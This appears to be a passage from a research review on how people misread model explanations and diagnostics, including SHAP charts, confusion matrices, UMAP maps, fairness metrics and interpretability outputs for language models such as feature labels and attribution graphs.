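Xuan and colleagues call such explanations "leaky", a term they adapt from software engineering. Programmers use abstractions, which are simple interfaces that hide complicated machinery. An abstraction leaks when someone can't use it correctly without knowing about the hidden part. A SHAP chart hides the fact that its numbers are comparisons with an average. Whether that makes the chart leaky depends on the reader's question. Readers can manage without this detail if they only want to know which features moved the score most, but they need it to work out what to change, and are likely to make something up if it isn't there.

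This account predicts which mistakes people will make, and it puts some responsibility on the people who design outputs. But Xuan and colleagues support it with the same nine interviews they used to develop it. They also asked every question about every output, including questions that couldn't be answered from it, which may have encouraged people to come up with an answer. When they later tested a remedy with 316 people, they included "cannot tell" as an option, and most people who got no help still over-read the outputs.

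### Why seeing everything side by side didn't fix the errors

If people over-read an output because it lacks information they want, showing them that information should help. In the 2023 study, Xuan and colleagues suggested combining explanations that fill each other's gaps. Participants in the 2026 interviews worked with this approach, seeing all three outputs on one dashboard that contained the answer to every question.

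People often stuck with whichever output they found most intuitive and used the others to confirm what they already believed. One participant ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw that the SHAP values gave a similar ranking, and took this as proof that ICE curves show importance. The match showed only that the two rankings agreed for this applicant. Another participant decided that the number of loans had helped the score "since it is at the peak of the curve", and took its absence from the counterfactual as further proof. This participant's two mistaken readings supported each other. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes the same process in education research, where learners' false beliefs reinforce one another and resist change.

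When outputs seemed to conflict, people sometimes ignored one of them. One participant who couldn't make sense of the increases and decreases on the SHAP chart used the ICE curves for everything.

The researchers then let people question a chatbot, which chose an explanation to suit each question. This didn't reliably correct the errors either. One participant found it "very confusing" that the ranking of features for the whole model differed from the ranking for the applicant. Another read about SHAP values but still believed that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones. The chatbot had answered their questions without telling them what was wrong with their earlier reasoning.

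The participants had already answered the questions from each output alone, so their mistakes had time to become fixed before they saw the dashboard. People who started with the dashboard might have used the right output from the beginning. The evidence consists of quotations, not counts of how many people corrected themselves, so it shows that a dashboard can reinforce errors but not that it usually does.

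### The illusion of explanatory depth

People may also stop too early because they feel they already understand. Psychologists call this feeling the illusion of explanatory depth. For example, people believe they know how a bicycle or a crossbow works, then rate their understanding lower when they have to explain it.

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) looked for this illusion in people reading SHAP values. Forty people recruited through a university mailing list took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. They saw a table of 16 loan requests, with each cell shaded according to its SHAP value, and tried to work out how the model predicted defaults. They then wrote an explanation of the model, predicted its output for new cases and saw how well they had done. After each step, they rated their understanding from 1 to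 7.

| Average self-rating after | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | Not included | 4.33 |
| Exploring the SHAP values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

Most people claimed at least to understand the relative importance of the features, which is what a rating of 4 meant. On the eight-question test, the moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the others averaged 2.66. Guessing would give 1.86, so both groups had learned something, but much less than they thought.

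Only the moderated group showed the classic illusion, as their ratings clearly dropped after they tried to explain the model. The crowd workers hardly changed their ratings until they saw their marks. Anyone who learns that they got fewer than three out of eight questions right is likely to feel less sure, whatever caused their overconfidence. The crowd workers spent less time writing than the moderated group (6.7 minutes against 10.9), so they may not have tried hard enough to discover the gaps in their knowledge.

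The SHAP values can't account for all of the overconfidence either. The crowd workers had already rated their understanding at 4.33 after seeing only predictions. Their rating rose by only 0.42 after they saw the SHAP values, and part of that increase may come from the extra time they spent with the data.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments show how they drew false general rules from single cases. They looked for patterns in the colours and remembered striking examples, such as high-risk borrowers who were self-employed and lived in rural areas, but missed that another feature also mattered. Some assumed that a feature's effect always goes in one direction, and called the model illogical when it didn't. The interviewees who applied one person's ICE curves to everyone else over-generalised in much the same way.

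The illusion explains why people don't look for gaps in what they know, but not why they fill a gap with a particular wrong answer. It could also be stronger in people who know little about AI. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), a survey of experiments, cites a study in which novices gained less from explanations than experts but were more likely to be satisfied without good reason.

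### Everyday ideas about behaviour

People are used to explaining what other people do, and they may explain models the same way. In *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) divide an everyday explanation into what someone believed or wanted, the circumstances that led to it, and any outside causes that affected the result. They argue that if an explanation of a model leaves out one of these parts, readers may fill it in incorrectly.

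In one example, a self-driving car crashes into a wall. Debris on its camera made the software classify a 20 km/h sign as a 50 km/h sign, so the car drove at 50, hit a hidden bump and left the road. Someone who is correctly told that the car was driving at 50 in a 20 zone, but not why, might wrongly conclude that the software ignores speed limits.

Highlighted text is especially easy to misread in this way. Some tools highlight the words that most affected a prediction, and the colours show only that effect. But people highlight text for many reasons, such as to mark a definition, something unclear or something they disagree with. A reader who imagines that a person did the highlighting may assume that the model "noticed" or "understood" the marked words.

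Jacovi and colleagues' analysis is conceptual, but it cites an experiment by Ehsan and colleagues that included computer science students on an AI course. These students, like people without AI training, attributed human-like thinking to AI systems on the basis of explanations. The effect was stronger when the explanations were in ordinary language. This suggests that technical training doesn't remove the habit, though students may not be typical of working practitioners.

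For Jacovi and colleagues, an explanation succeeds if the reader's picture of the model is coherent, meaning that further observations don't contradict it. This definition is risky, because the dashboard participants read several outputs in ways that were coherent but wrong. One could reply that they hadn't seen enough cases. A case like the second bank applicant's would expose their mistake, because her ICE curve for balance is steep even though balance has a SHAP value of zero. But someone has to choose that case, and a reader who already feels sure has little reason to look for it.

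### Too much detail

Readers may also go wrong because an output contains more than they can process. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, had lay people look at models that estimated apartment prices. People who could see the workings of a model with few features were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing the workings made people worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, apparently because there was too much information.

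Overload could explain part of the 2023 results. The full model contained the most information, but people got only half of its answerable statements right. They also rated it as less detailed than the bar chart, perhaps because they couldn't use the detail it had. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* similarly concludes that a moderate level of detail may be best for understanding.

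Information overload mainly explains why people miss information in an output, and is a much weaker explanation for why they conclude things the output doesn't show. The bar chart of feature importance was simple, yet people correctly judged only about 20% of the statements that it could not settle. Removing more detail would not have helped them see that the bars don't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction.

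### Distorted displays

Some errors happen earlier, when people look at the marks on the screen. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022), in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, asked crowd workers how important highlighted words had been to a model. The strength of the colour showed this importance directly, but irrelevant properties such as word length also affected the answers. Adjusting the colours to compensate for these biases reduced some of the distortion, as did replacing the highlighting with bar charts.

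Bar charts can also make small effects look large. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) points out that SHAP's plots contain long bars even when every feature has only a small effect. If each chart's axis stretches to fit its data, a contribution of half a point can look as large on one applicant's chart as a contribution of 20 points on another's. A reader who compares the charts without checking the axes will think the two features mattered equally.

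These errors differ from those in the interviews because here readers misread information that the output contains. Better drawing alone would not prevent the errors in the interviews.

### Where the explanations disagree

The explanations can all be true, since each describes a different stage of reading. But they account for different errors, and the remedies based on them sometimes conflict.

| Explanation | Error it explains best | Remedy it suggests |
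|---|---|---|
| Leaky explanations | Reading a SHAP value's sign as advice, or steepness as importance | Reveal the hidden detail that matters for the reader's question |
| Illusion of explanatory depth | Being sure of a general rule based on a few cases | Make readers explain or predict, then show them their mistakes |
| Everyday ideas about behaviour | Inventing a reason for what the model did | Supply the missing causes and let readers explore contrasting cases |
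| Overload | Missing something that the output shows | Show less |
| Distorted display | Misjudging how large an effect is | Redraw the output |

The overload and leakiness explanations conflict most clearly over how much to show. A designer who blames overload would remove the note explaining that SHAP values are comparisons with an average, while one who blames leakiness would add it. Xuan and colleagues try to avoid this conflict by showing only the detail relevant to the reader's current question. That requires a way to find out what the question is, which a printed chart doesn't provide.

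There is a similar conflict over how much effort reading should take. Overload is a reason to make reading easier, but the illusion of explanatory depth is a reason to make it harder, at least until readers have tested themselves. Bounded rationality, which Kaur and colleagues use to explain data scientists' mistakes, is also a reason to slow readers down. The idea of leaky explanations also predicts which plausible answer people will settle for.

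Studying practitioners could help distinguish these explanations. If missing details cause the errors, people who know how SHAP values or ICE curves are calculated should make fewer of them. If a feeling of understanding causes them, familiarity with the tools could make practitioners more confident without making them more careful. The 2023 study found no significant link between machine learning literacy and recognising unanswerable statements, but its participants were crowd workers who rated their own literacy.

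Krishna and colleagues' interviews with data scientists are better evidence that leaky outputs can mislead professionals. Most of the data scientists compared the signs of LIME and SHAP explanations. They knew that the hidden calculations made the numbers impossible to compare, but didn't realize that the same was true of the signs.

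## Are confusion matrices, calibration plots and other diagnostics read more reliably?

Diagnostic tools mostly output counts, percentages and pictures of the data, which look more familiar than SHAP values. But readers often draw conclusions from these outputs that depend on information they leave out, such as how common an outcome is in real use or what the rest of the data looks like.

### Confusion matrices

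Suppose a bank's fraud model checks 10,000 payments, of which 1% are fraudulent. It flags 90% of the fraudulent payments, but also 5% of the legitimate ones.

| | Fraudulent | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The model classifies 9,495 payments correctly, so its accuracy is about 95%. But only 90 of the 585 flagged payments, or 15%, are fraudulent. Someone who hears that the model "catches 90% of fraud" and concludes that a flagged payment is 90% likely to be fraudulent overestimates the probability about sixfold. Accuracy is no better a guide, because a model that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate.

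Practitioners can make this mistake even if they read every cell correctly. Data scientists often test models on data with extra positive cases, because positives are rare in practice. If half of the 10,000 test payments were fraudulent, the same model would flag 4,500 fraudulent payments and 250 legitimate ones, so 95% of its alarms would be right. The matrix would be accurate for the test data, but it couldn't show that only 15% of alarms would be right in use.

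Beauxis-Aussalet, van Doorn and Hardman (2019), in *Supporting End-User Understanding of Classification Errors*, point out that error displays are typically designed for experts who want to improve a model. Shen, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding*, surveyed 102 crowd workers to study how lay people read the standard confusion matrix. Of these, 98% had trouble with terms such as "false positive", and 54% were unsure in which direction to read the table.

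The researchers then gave 483 other crowd workers 11 questions about an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will re-offend. Each saw either the standard matrix, the same matrix with labels such as "labelled high risk" and "re-offended", or a flow chart, tree diagram or bar chart with those labels.

| | Standard matrix | Matrix with plain labels | Flow chart with plain labels |
|---|---|---|---|
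| Looking up a count (4 questions) | 69% | 90% | 92% |
| Comparing groups and working out percentages (4) | 66% | 72% | 79% |
| Predicting what would happen to a new defendant (3) | 42% | 58% | 69% |
| All questions | 60% | 74% | 81% |
| "Easy to understand" (1 to 7) | 2.9 | 5.1 | 4.8 |

The benefit of plain labels is well established, and providing them takes no extra work. The flow chart's advantage over the relabelled matrix is less certain. Its p-value is about 0.03, which would not be significant after correcting for the three new designs tested. The tree diagram made no difference, and the bar chart helped only with the last kind of question.

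Labels mainly helped people find numbers. They had no measurable effect on the second group of questions, which included the two percentages people are most likely to mix up: the share of people who did not re-offend that were labelled high risk, and the share of people labelled high risk that did not re-offend. The published scores combine these with easier questions, so they don't show how often people confused the two. Re-offending is also far more common than fraud in the example above, so the experiment didn't test rare outcomes, where the confusion does most harm. Data scientists already know the terms and would probably gain less from new labels, but that knowledge doesn't help them predict how rare fraud will be next year.

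### Calibration plots and error bars

A calibration plot compares predicted probabilities with how often the predicted event happened. For example, the software might group all the loans with a predicted default risk of around 20% and draw a dot whose height shows the share that defaulted. If the model is well calibrated, the dots lie close to the diagonal.

Readers can easily mistake good calibration for a good model. In the bank's table of 1,000 old loans, 200 borrowers defaulted. A model that gave every applicant a risk of 20% would have a single dot on the plot's diagonal, but it couldn't distinguish borrowers who will default from those who will repay. A dot on the diagonal can also average over groups with different default rates. If employees with a predicted risk of 20% default 10% of the time, and an equal number of self-employed people with the same predicted risk default 30% of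 the time, their shared dot is still on the diagonal.

The opposite mistake is to see a fault where there is only noise. If only ten loans had a predicted risk of 90% and seven of them defaulted, the dot would be 20 points below the diagonal. Even with perfect calibration, seven or fewer would default about 7% of the time, and a plot with ten such dots would often have at least one that far off.

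Error bars are hard to interpret when a plot doesn't say whether they show 95% confidence intervals or standard errors. With either kind, overlap is an unreliable test of whether two models differ. Suppose two models get 80% and 84% right, each on its own 1,000 test cases. Their 95% confidence intervals run from 77.5% to 82.5% and from 81.7% to 86.3%. A reader may conclude from the overlap that the models don't differ reliably, but a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of 0.02. Bars that show one standard error are about half as long, so they wouldn't overlap for models with 80% and 83%, although the p-value for that difference is 0.08.

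There is little evidence on how often data scientists make any of these mistakes.

### Two-dimensional maps of data

Practitioners often want to see whether a dataset or a model's internal activity contains groups. Each case may have hundreds of features, so methods such as t-SNE and UMAP plot it as a dot on a two-dimensional map. These two methods mainly keep close neighbours together and push everything else apart. They treat similarity as almost yes-or-no, so the map loses much of the information about how far apart the cases are.

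Suppose customers fall into three groups, and group A is ten times closer to group B than to group C. A t-SNE map may show all three equally far apart, because no customer has a neighbour in another group. It may also show a tight group and a loose one at the same size. A reader therefore can't conclude from the map that A resembles C as much as it resembles B, or that two groups are equally varied.

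In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 papers that present systems or methods for visual analysis to check how often researchers use the maps for such purposes. t-SNE appeared in 75 papers and UMAP in 31. Both methods are well suited to finding a case's neighbours, spotting outliers and identifying clusters, but poorly suited to judging distances between cases or clusters, comparing how dense clusters are, or seeing how clearly known classes separate. Two older methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and multidimensional scaling, are better for these last three tasks.

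Researchers mostly chose a suitable method when they needed neighbours, outliers or clusters, but did so much less often when they needed distances, densities or class separation. t-SNE was misused most often, and UMAP had the highest rate of misuse. About 44% of all the papers gave no reason for their choice of method. The pattern was similar in papers published after two well-known guides to reading these maps, from 2016 and 2019, so published advice doesn't seem to have solved the problem.

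These papers had passed peer review, which makes them better evidence about professionals than most studies of SHAP plots. But Jeon and colleagues counted unsuitable uses, not false conclusions, and an unsuitable use can still lead to a true conclusion. For example, two classes that look separate on a UMAP map may really be separate. The results may also not apply to other fields. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that researchers in biology, chemistry, physics and business use simple methods like PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP, though it also found uses that could lead to spurious interpretations.

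Interviews with 12 researchers who use these maps suggest why the misuse continues. Three used UMAP because they thought reviewers might criticise anything else. Another said, "My advisor recommended UMAP, and I used it without verification". Eight had adjusted the settings by hand to get a map that looked good or was easy to interpret, with well-separated clusters, and four of them didn't understand what the settings did. This is a problem with the output as well as the reading, because later readers see only the version that looked best. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (2025), a review, cites a study in which people preferred maps that "catch the eye", which depended partly on how clearly the classes were separated. The review notes that user studies of these maps are relatively rare.

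UMAP maps can show clusters that aren't in the data. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) discusses a UMAP map from a project to sequence the genomes of a million American volunteers, coloured by self-reported race. The map was criticised because its seemingly well-defined clusters were an artefact of UMAP and the figure didn't warn readers about this. Running UMAP again would expose some artefacts, because the maps of some datasets change from run to run. But the maps of other datasets are extremely stable even when they are fitting noise. The proposed redesign therefore combines many maps, and for the stable datasets it also changes the data slightly before making each one. This addresses false structure, but a reader could still misjudge the distance between two real clusters.

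### Error slices

A model with high average accuracy can still do badly on one group of photos, such as photos of stop signs in snow. When nobody has labelled the photos by weather, a slice discovery algorithm can search for slices, which are groups of similar photos with many errors. A person then has to look at each slice and describe what its photos have in common.

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people correctly describe where a model does badly after looking at groups of photos, called slices. They trained a model to detect objects in everyday photos and showed its results to 15 computer science students who had taken a graduate course or worked in machine learning or a related field. Each student saw 12 slices, each with 20 photos, and wrote down where the model seemed to do badly. Some slices came from two algorithms,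 Domino and PlaneSpot, and others were random collections of photos in which the model had missed the object. The researchers then found more photos that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those photos was more than 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy for that object.

| | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct descriptions | 35% | 49% | 73% |
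| Photos that fit the description (of 20) | 8.8 | 12.8 | 12.9 |

Overall, 70 of the 136 descriptions (51%) that the researchers could check were correct. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. The researchers left out another 44 descriptions because they found too few matching photos, and the success rate for these could differ.

The most useful finding for practitioners is that a description that fits most of a slice's photos is no more likely to be correct than one that fits fewer. Students found the slices from both algorithms easier to describe than random errors. But descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photos were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the algorithms' slices.

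This is probably because the algorithms look for errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of all stop signs, and also 30% of the 200 stop signs in snow. An algorithm could fill a slice with 20 of the 60 snowy photos the model got wrong. Every photo in the slice would be a mistake in snow, so snow would look like the cause. The slice would leave out the 140 snowy photos the model got right, so it couldn't show how the model does on snowy photos in general.

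Readers also disagreed about what the slices showed. Three students saw each slice. All three described the same group for only a quarter of the algorithms' slices, and they gave three different answers for 30%. One of the clearer slices showed broccoli on pizza. A company that relied on one person's description could spend months collecting photos of snow for nothing. Checking the description on new photos first, as the researchers did, takes much less work. Several students said they wanted to see more photos. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should look for examples that contradict a user's description, though they did not test this.

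### Fairness metrics

Fairness metrics compare a model's decisions or error rates between groups, so many of them come from confusion matrices. Demographic parity requires that the same share of each group gets a good outcome, such as a job offer. One version of equal opportunity requires that employers reject the same share of qualified people in each group. If a company rejects 5 of 20 qualified men and 2 of 8 qualified women, it meets this requirement because both rates are 25%. It might still hire many unqualified men and no unqualified women, because the metric ignores unqualified applicants. Equalized odds also requires that employers hire the same share of unqualified people in each group.

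In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) presented fairness definitions to American adults as hiring rules. One question was whether a rule always lets the manager make offers only to the most qualified applicants. In the first study, 147 people answered an average of 6.2 out of 9 questions correctly on demographic parity. In the second, 349 people each saw one of four rules and answered an average of 53% of the questions correctly. Seven of the nine questions were true/false or yes/no, so neither score is far above chance.

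The rule about rejecting qualified people had the lowest scores, and several participants couldn't see why a company would reject them at all. But this rule may not be the most difficult, because its score is based on fewer questions. Many questions in the second study didn't correlate well with the rest of the test, so the researchers dropped them separately for each rule, which left four questions for this rule and seven or eight for each of the others.

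Self-rated understanding correlated with the score in the first study (0.39) but not in the second. People who understood their rule less well also tended to dislike it less (a correlation of 0.11). That correlation is too weak to predict any one person's reaction, but it is a reason not to treat a lack of objections to a fairness rule as informed agreement. The low scores of the human resources staff and job seekers who used the fairness dashboard also suggest that people without technical training find these metrics hard.

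The evidence from practitioners shows how they work rather than how well they understand a metric. *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits* (Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2022) reports observations of 11 people from industry who had dealt with fairness problems but never used a fairness toolkit. The participants built a model to predict which Portuguese school students needed tutoring, then tried two toolkits, Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, while thinking aloud.

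Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive feature, and seven of those tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring such features. None of the seven considered that other features might reveal the same information. If boys and girls choose different courses, a model that uses course data can still treat them differently. Removing the sex column from the data altogether would also prevent practitioners from using the toolkit to check for this by comparing results for boys and girls.

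The toolkits also influenced what people chose to predict. Of the seven participants who had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, five switched to predicting a category after seeing that the toolkits supported this better. A fairness metric for a category such as "needs tutoring" then depends on where the practitioner sets the cut-off, so a model that looks fair at one cut-off may look unfair at another. Only two participants objected to letting the software determine the problem. Deng and colleagues chose people who were new to the toolkits, so more experienced users might do better. The researchers suggest adding warnings and checklists to the toolkits but did not test them.

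### Residual plots

A residual is the actual value minus the prediction. If a model predicts that a house will sell for $300,000 and it sells for $320,000, the residual is $20,000. Analysts plot the residuals against the predictions to look for a curve or a fan shape, which would mean that the model has missed something. Otherwise, the dots should have no pattern. But random dots often seem to form one, and *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (2023) notes that it is hard to judge correctly that a plot has no pattern, especially for students and new analysts.

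The "lineup" guards against mistaking chance patterns in a residual plot for faults in the model. Software hides the real plot among 19 others made from residuals simulated as if the model were correct, and a viewer picks the one that looks most different. If the real plot has no pattern, the viewer has a 1 in 20 chance of picking it, which matches the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. More viewers make the test stronger. With five independent viewers, at least three would pick the real plot by chance only about once in 860 lineups.

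Viewers of the same lineup are not fully independent, though, because one simulated plot may stand out by chance and everyone may pick it. *Utilizing Distance Metrics on Lineups to Examine What People Read From Data* (2014) mentions the related problem that a lineup can include only a few of the many plots that chance could produce. It also describes an experiment by Majumder and colleagues in which lineups performed about as well as conventional tests in a setting where both were possible. Analysts would normally use the conventional test there, so lineups are most useful where no suitable test exists.

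A lineup works only if the viewer hasn't already seen the real plot, so a data scientist checking residuals has to look at the lineup before the plot itself or ask a colleague to judge it. The method also doesn't help the viewer work out what a real pattern means.

### Compared with explanations of a model

Diagnostics are probably easier to read than feature-importance plots when the reader only has to find a number. Lay people answered 90% of such questions correctly with a plainly labelled confusion matrix. Diagnostics are not clearly more reliable when the reader has to generalise. Students with machine learning training were wrong about half of the error slices that the researchers could check, and published researchers often use t-SNE and UMAP maps to judge properties that these maps distort. None of these studies gave the same readers both kinds of output, so the comparison is indirect.

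The evidence is thinnest for calibration plots and error bars. The comprehension tests for confusion matrices and fairness metrics are reasonably large, but their participants were lay people. The study of slices had only 15 participants. The research on residual plots supports using lineups as a safeguard, but doesn't show how often analysts see false patterns when they look at a single plot.

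## How well do people read outputs about language models?

Researchers can test whether someone has read a confusion matrix correctly by checking their answers against the counts. Outputs about language models are harder to test because the correct reading is rarely known in advance. Researchers first have to experiment on the model to find out, for example, what a direction in its internal activity stands for or which sentence of its written reasoning led to its answer. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that almost all the evidence on how people read interpretability outputs comes from other kinds of tools.

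### How a feature gets its label

A second language model often writes the labels for a sparse autoencoder's features. Software first runs the original model on a large collection of text and records how strongly a feature activates on each passage. The second model then describes what some of these passages have in common, often the ones that activate the feature most strongly. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), for example, used the ten sentences with the highest activation. To score the label, another model uses it to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that don't.

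The passages that activate a feature most strongly are not a representative sample of all the passages that activate it. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* shows a feature whose strongest examples were about nuclear weapons, while a weaker one was about sending troops to Afghanistan and Iraq. Scoring may not show whether "nuclear weapons" or "war" describes the feature better. If the passages that don't activate the feature are chosen at random, most will be about subjects such as sport or cooking, and either description will distinguish them fairly well from the passages that activate it.

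*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) shows how a highly rated label can mislead. The study tested GPT-2 small, an early language model, on 300 prompts in which it had to work out who receives an object. The model failed on 61 of them. One feature was active in 42 of the failures but in only three of the 239 successes. Its automatic label, "references to cryptographic keys and key management concepts", had an average score of 96 out of 100. The feature was responding to the plain word "keys", one of the eight objects in the prompts, but a reader relying on the label could easily conclude that the model fails when it confuses the task with encryption.

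Researchers knew about this problem before sparse autoencoders became popular. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues found that single neurons in an earlier language model could seem to encode one simple concept when they encoded something far more complex. One cause was that common text collections cover only a narrow range of possible English sentences. A pattern can therefore look consistent in one collection and disappear in another, which is a good reason to test a label on several collections.

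Someone who sees ten accurate examples of a feature's behavior and assumes the feature always behaves that way is misreading them. When a language model makes the same mistake and the tool prints its conclusion as a label, the output itself is wrong.

It is hard to say how many feature labels are wrong. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) examined 100 cases in which a model's description of a feature scored badly against the existing label. The low score was due to a faulty existing label in 43.5% of cases and a faulty new description in only 27%. These cases were selected for their low scores, so the share of bad labels overall could be much lower.

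More varied examples seem to produce better labels. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) compared labels based on passages from ordinary text with labels based on passages that a model had generated to activate the feature. The generated passages were less varied, and the labels based on them covered 38% of other passages that activated the feature, compared with 71% for the labels based on ordinary text.

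Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a feature's label weakly supported if it rests only on selected examples. Support is moderate if the label predicts the feature's activity on new passages, and stronger if it also holds up against difficult counterexamples and distinguishes the feature from similar ones. They also cite a study in which labels scored about as well on randomised models as on trained ones in several settings. A good average score therefore doesn't prove that the features reflect anything the model has learned.

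### Experts checking labels

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool that helps interpretability researchers find bad labels and work out what caused them. It sorts features into five categories:

| Category | Meaning | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | The labels match what the passages share | None |
| Missed syntax | The labels leave out a surface pattern, such as a shared word beginning | Label |
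| Missed context | The labels leave out a shared topic, domain or tone | Label |
| Noisy activation | The passages have no coherent pattern | Feature |
| Incoherent splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Features |

People who read one label at a time cannot see incoherent splitting. In one pair of features, the first responded to words starting with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", and the second responded only to "state". The labels were accurate, but a researcher who switched off the first feature to suppress all "sta" words would miss "state".

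Three researchers with one to three years of experience in interpretability used the tool on 16,384 features from Google's Gemma-2-9B model. For each feature, they could see passages ranging from weak to strong activation, labels from three language models, and the labels' scores. Each researcher spent about two hours and sorted roughly 100 features into final categories by hand. A classifier then used their judgements to categorise the rest. This method classed 45% to 51% of the features as well explained and 43% to 46% as noisy.

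To check the results, one of the tool's developers worked with the language model Claude Opus 4.8 to categorise by hand the 233 features that at least one expert had judged. The measure of agreement was macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones. A category's F1 is high only if the expert finds most of the features that belong there and includes few that don't.

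| Source of the categories | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores only | 0.36 |
| One expert, with the classifier's extensions | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| One expert, judgements by hand only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| One expert, the classifier's extensions only | 0.23 to 0.29 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |

Kim and colleagues recommend combining several experts' judgements. But the test included only features that at least one of the three had judged by hand, so combining all three replaced every extension with a human judgement. The combined result of 0.62 was no better than what the experts achieved individually by hand. Majority voting changed only 21 judgements, for a net gain of nine correct ones. The test therefore provides good evidence for looking at the features, but only weak support for the idea that experts correct one another's mistakes.

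The experts were much better than automatic scoring at recognising noise. They identified 67% to 87% of the noisy features, while automatic scoring identified 10% and rated 58% of them as well explained. The experts were also stricter, and recognised fewer of the well-explained features (55% to 75%, against 84%). The estimate that about half of all features are well explained is rough, because the reference categories are one person's judgement and the test contains many difficult features.

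Machine-written labels also influenced what one expert saw. This expert read the shared label "missing" before looking at a feature's passages, searched them for that idea, found few matches and rejected the label. The expert later noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the label, and reversed two other decisions in the same way. The two experts who looked at the passages first had no such reversals. This suggests that tools should show the evidence before the label, though three people are too few to be sure.

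### Patching and attribution graphs

A feature's label describes only when the feature is active. To find out what a part of the model does, researchers change it and look at the effect. One method, activation patching, uses two prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome". The researcher saves the model's internal activity at one layer and one word of the first prompt, then copies it in while the model runs on the second prompt. If the answer changes to "Paris", the copied activity was enough to change it for this prompt. That doesn't prove that the model stores the Eiffel Tower's location only there, or that the same place matters for other landmarks.

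Patching may change the answer through a route that the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an example from Makelov and colleagues, who patched a direction with two components. One tracked the concept but had no influence on the output, while the other could influence the output but was normally inactive. Patching passed the signal from the first to the second, which changed the answer.

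Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that this definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their method. Even if they are right that illusions are uncommon, a changed answer doesn't rule one out. An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the model may produce it by a second route when a researcher blocks the first.

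An attribution graph estimates the effects of many such interventions at once. Its nodes are features, and its arrows show how strongly a feature in one layer influences features in a later one. Each arrow's strength is a derivative, which measures the effect of a very small change. Researchers predict the effect of a larger change, such as switching a feature off, by multiplying the derivative by the size of that change.

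This can fail badly with a common kind of sparse autoencoder called TopK, which gives every feature a score, keeps the highest few and sets the rest to zero. Suppose it keeps two features, and switching off an earlier feature slightly changes the scores of B and C:

| Later feature | Score before | Score after | Value before | Value after | Graph's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
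| B | 6.0 | 5.9 | 6.0 | 0 | 5.9 |
| C | 5.8 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |

The graph keeps the original selection, so it doesn't show C replacing B even if it predicts the scores perfectly. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) tested five pairs of public TopK autoencoders for small language models. Switching off one feature changed the next layer's selection in 74% to 89% of cases, and weakening the feature by a tenth changed it in 19% to 25%.

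For the pair Li studied most closely, the graph's median error was 0.739, on a scale where 0 is exact and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Repeating the selection with the predicted scores reduced the error to 0.121, but the corrected values were worse at predicting the intervention's effect on the model's choice of verb form. The features that enter and leave the selection add up to a larger change than the change in the model itself, so some of the instability comes from the autoencoder's cut-off rather than from the model.

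A feature missing from such a graph may therefore still be relevant, since it may have fallen just below the cut-off. An arrow also doesn't reliably show what would happen if its source were removed. Li tested the graphs without human readers, so the results show how a careful reader could be misled but not how often this happens.

### What newcomers find hard

Before designing PatchLens, Lincroft and colleagues watched 13 philosophy graduate students use the logit lens, which shows the word a model would produce if it stopped at a given layer. The output is usually a heatmap with a row for each word of the prompt and a column for each layer.

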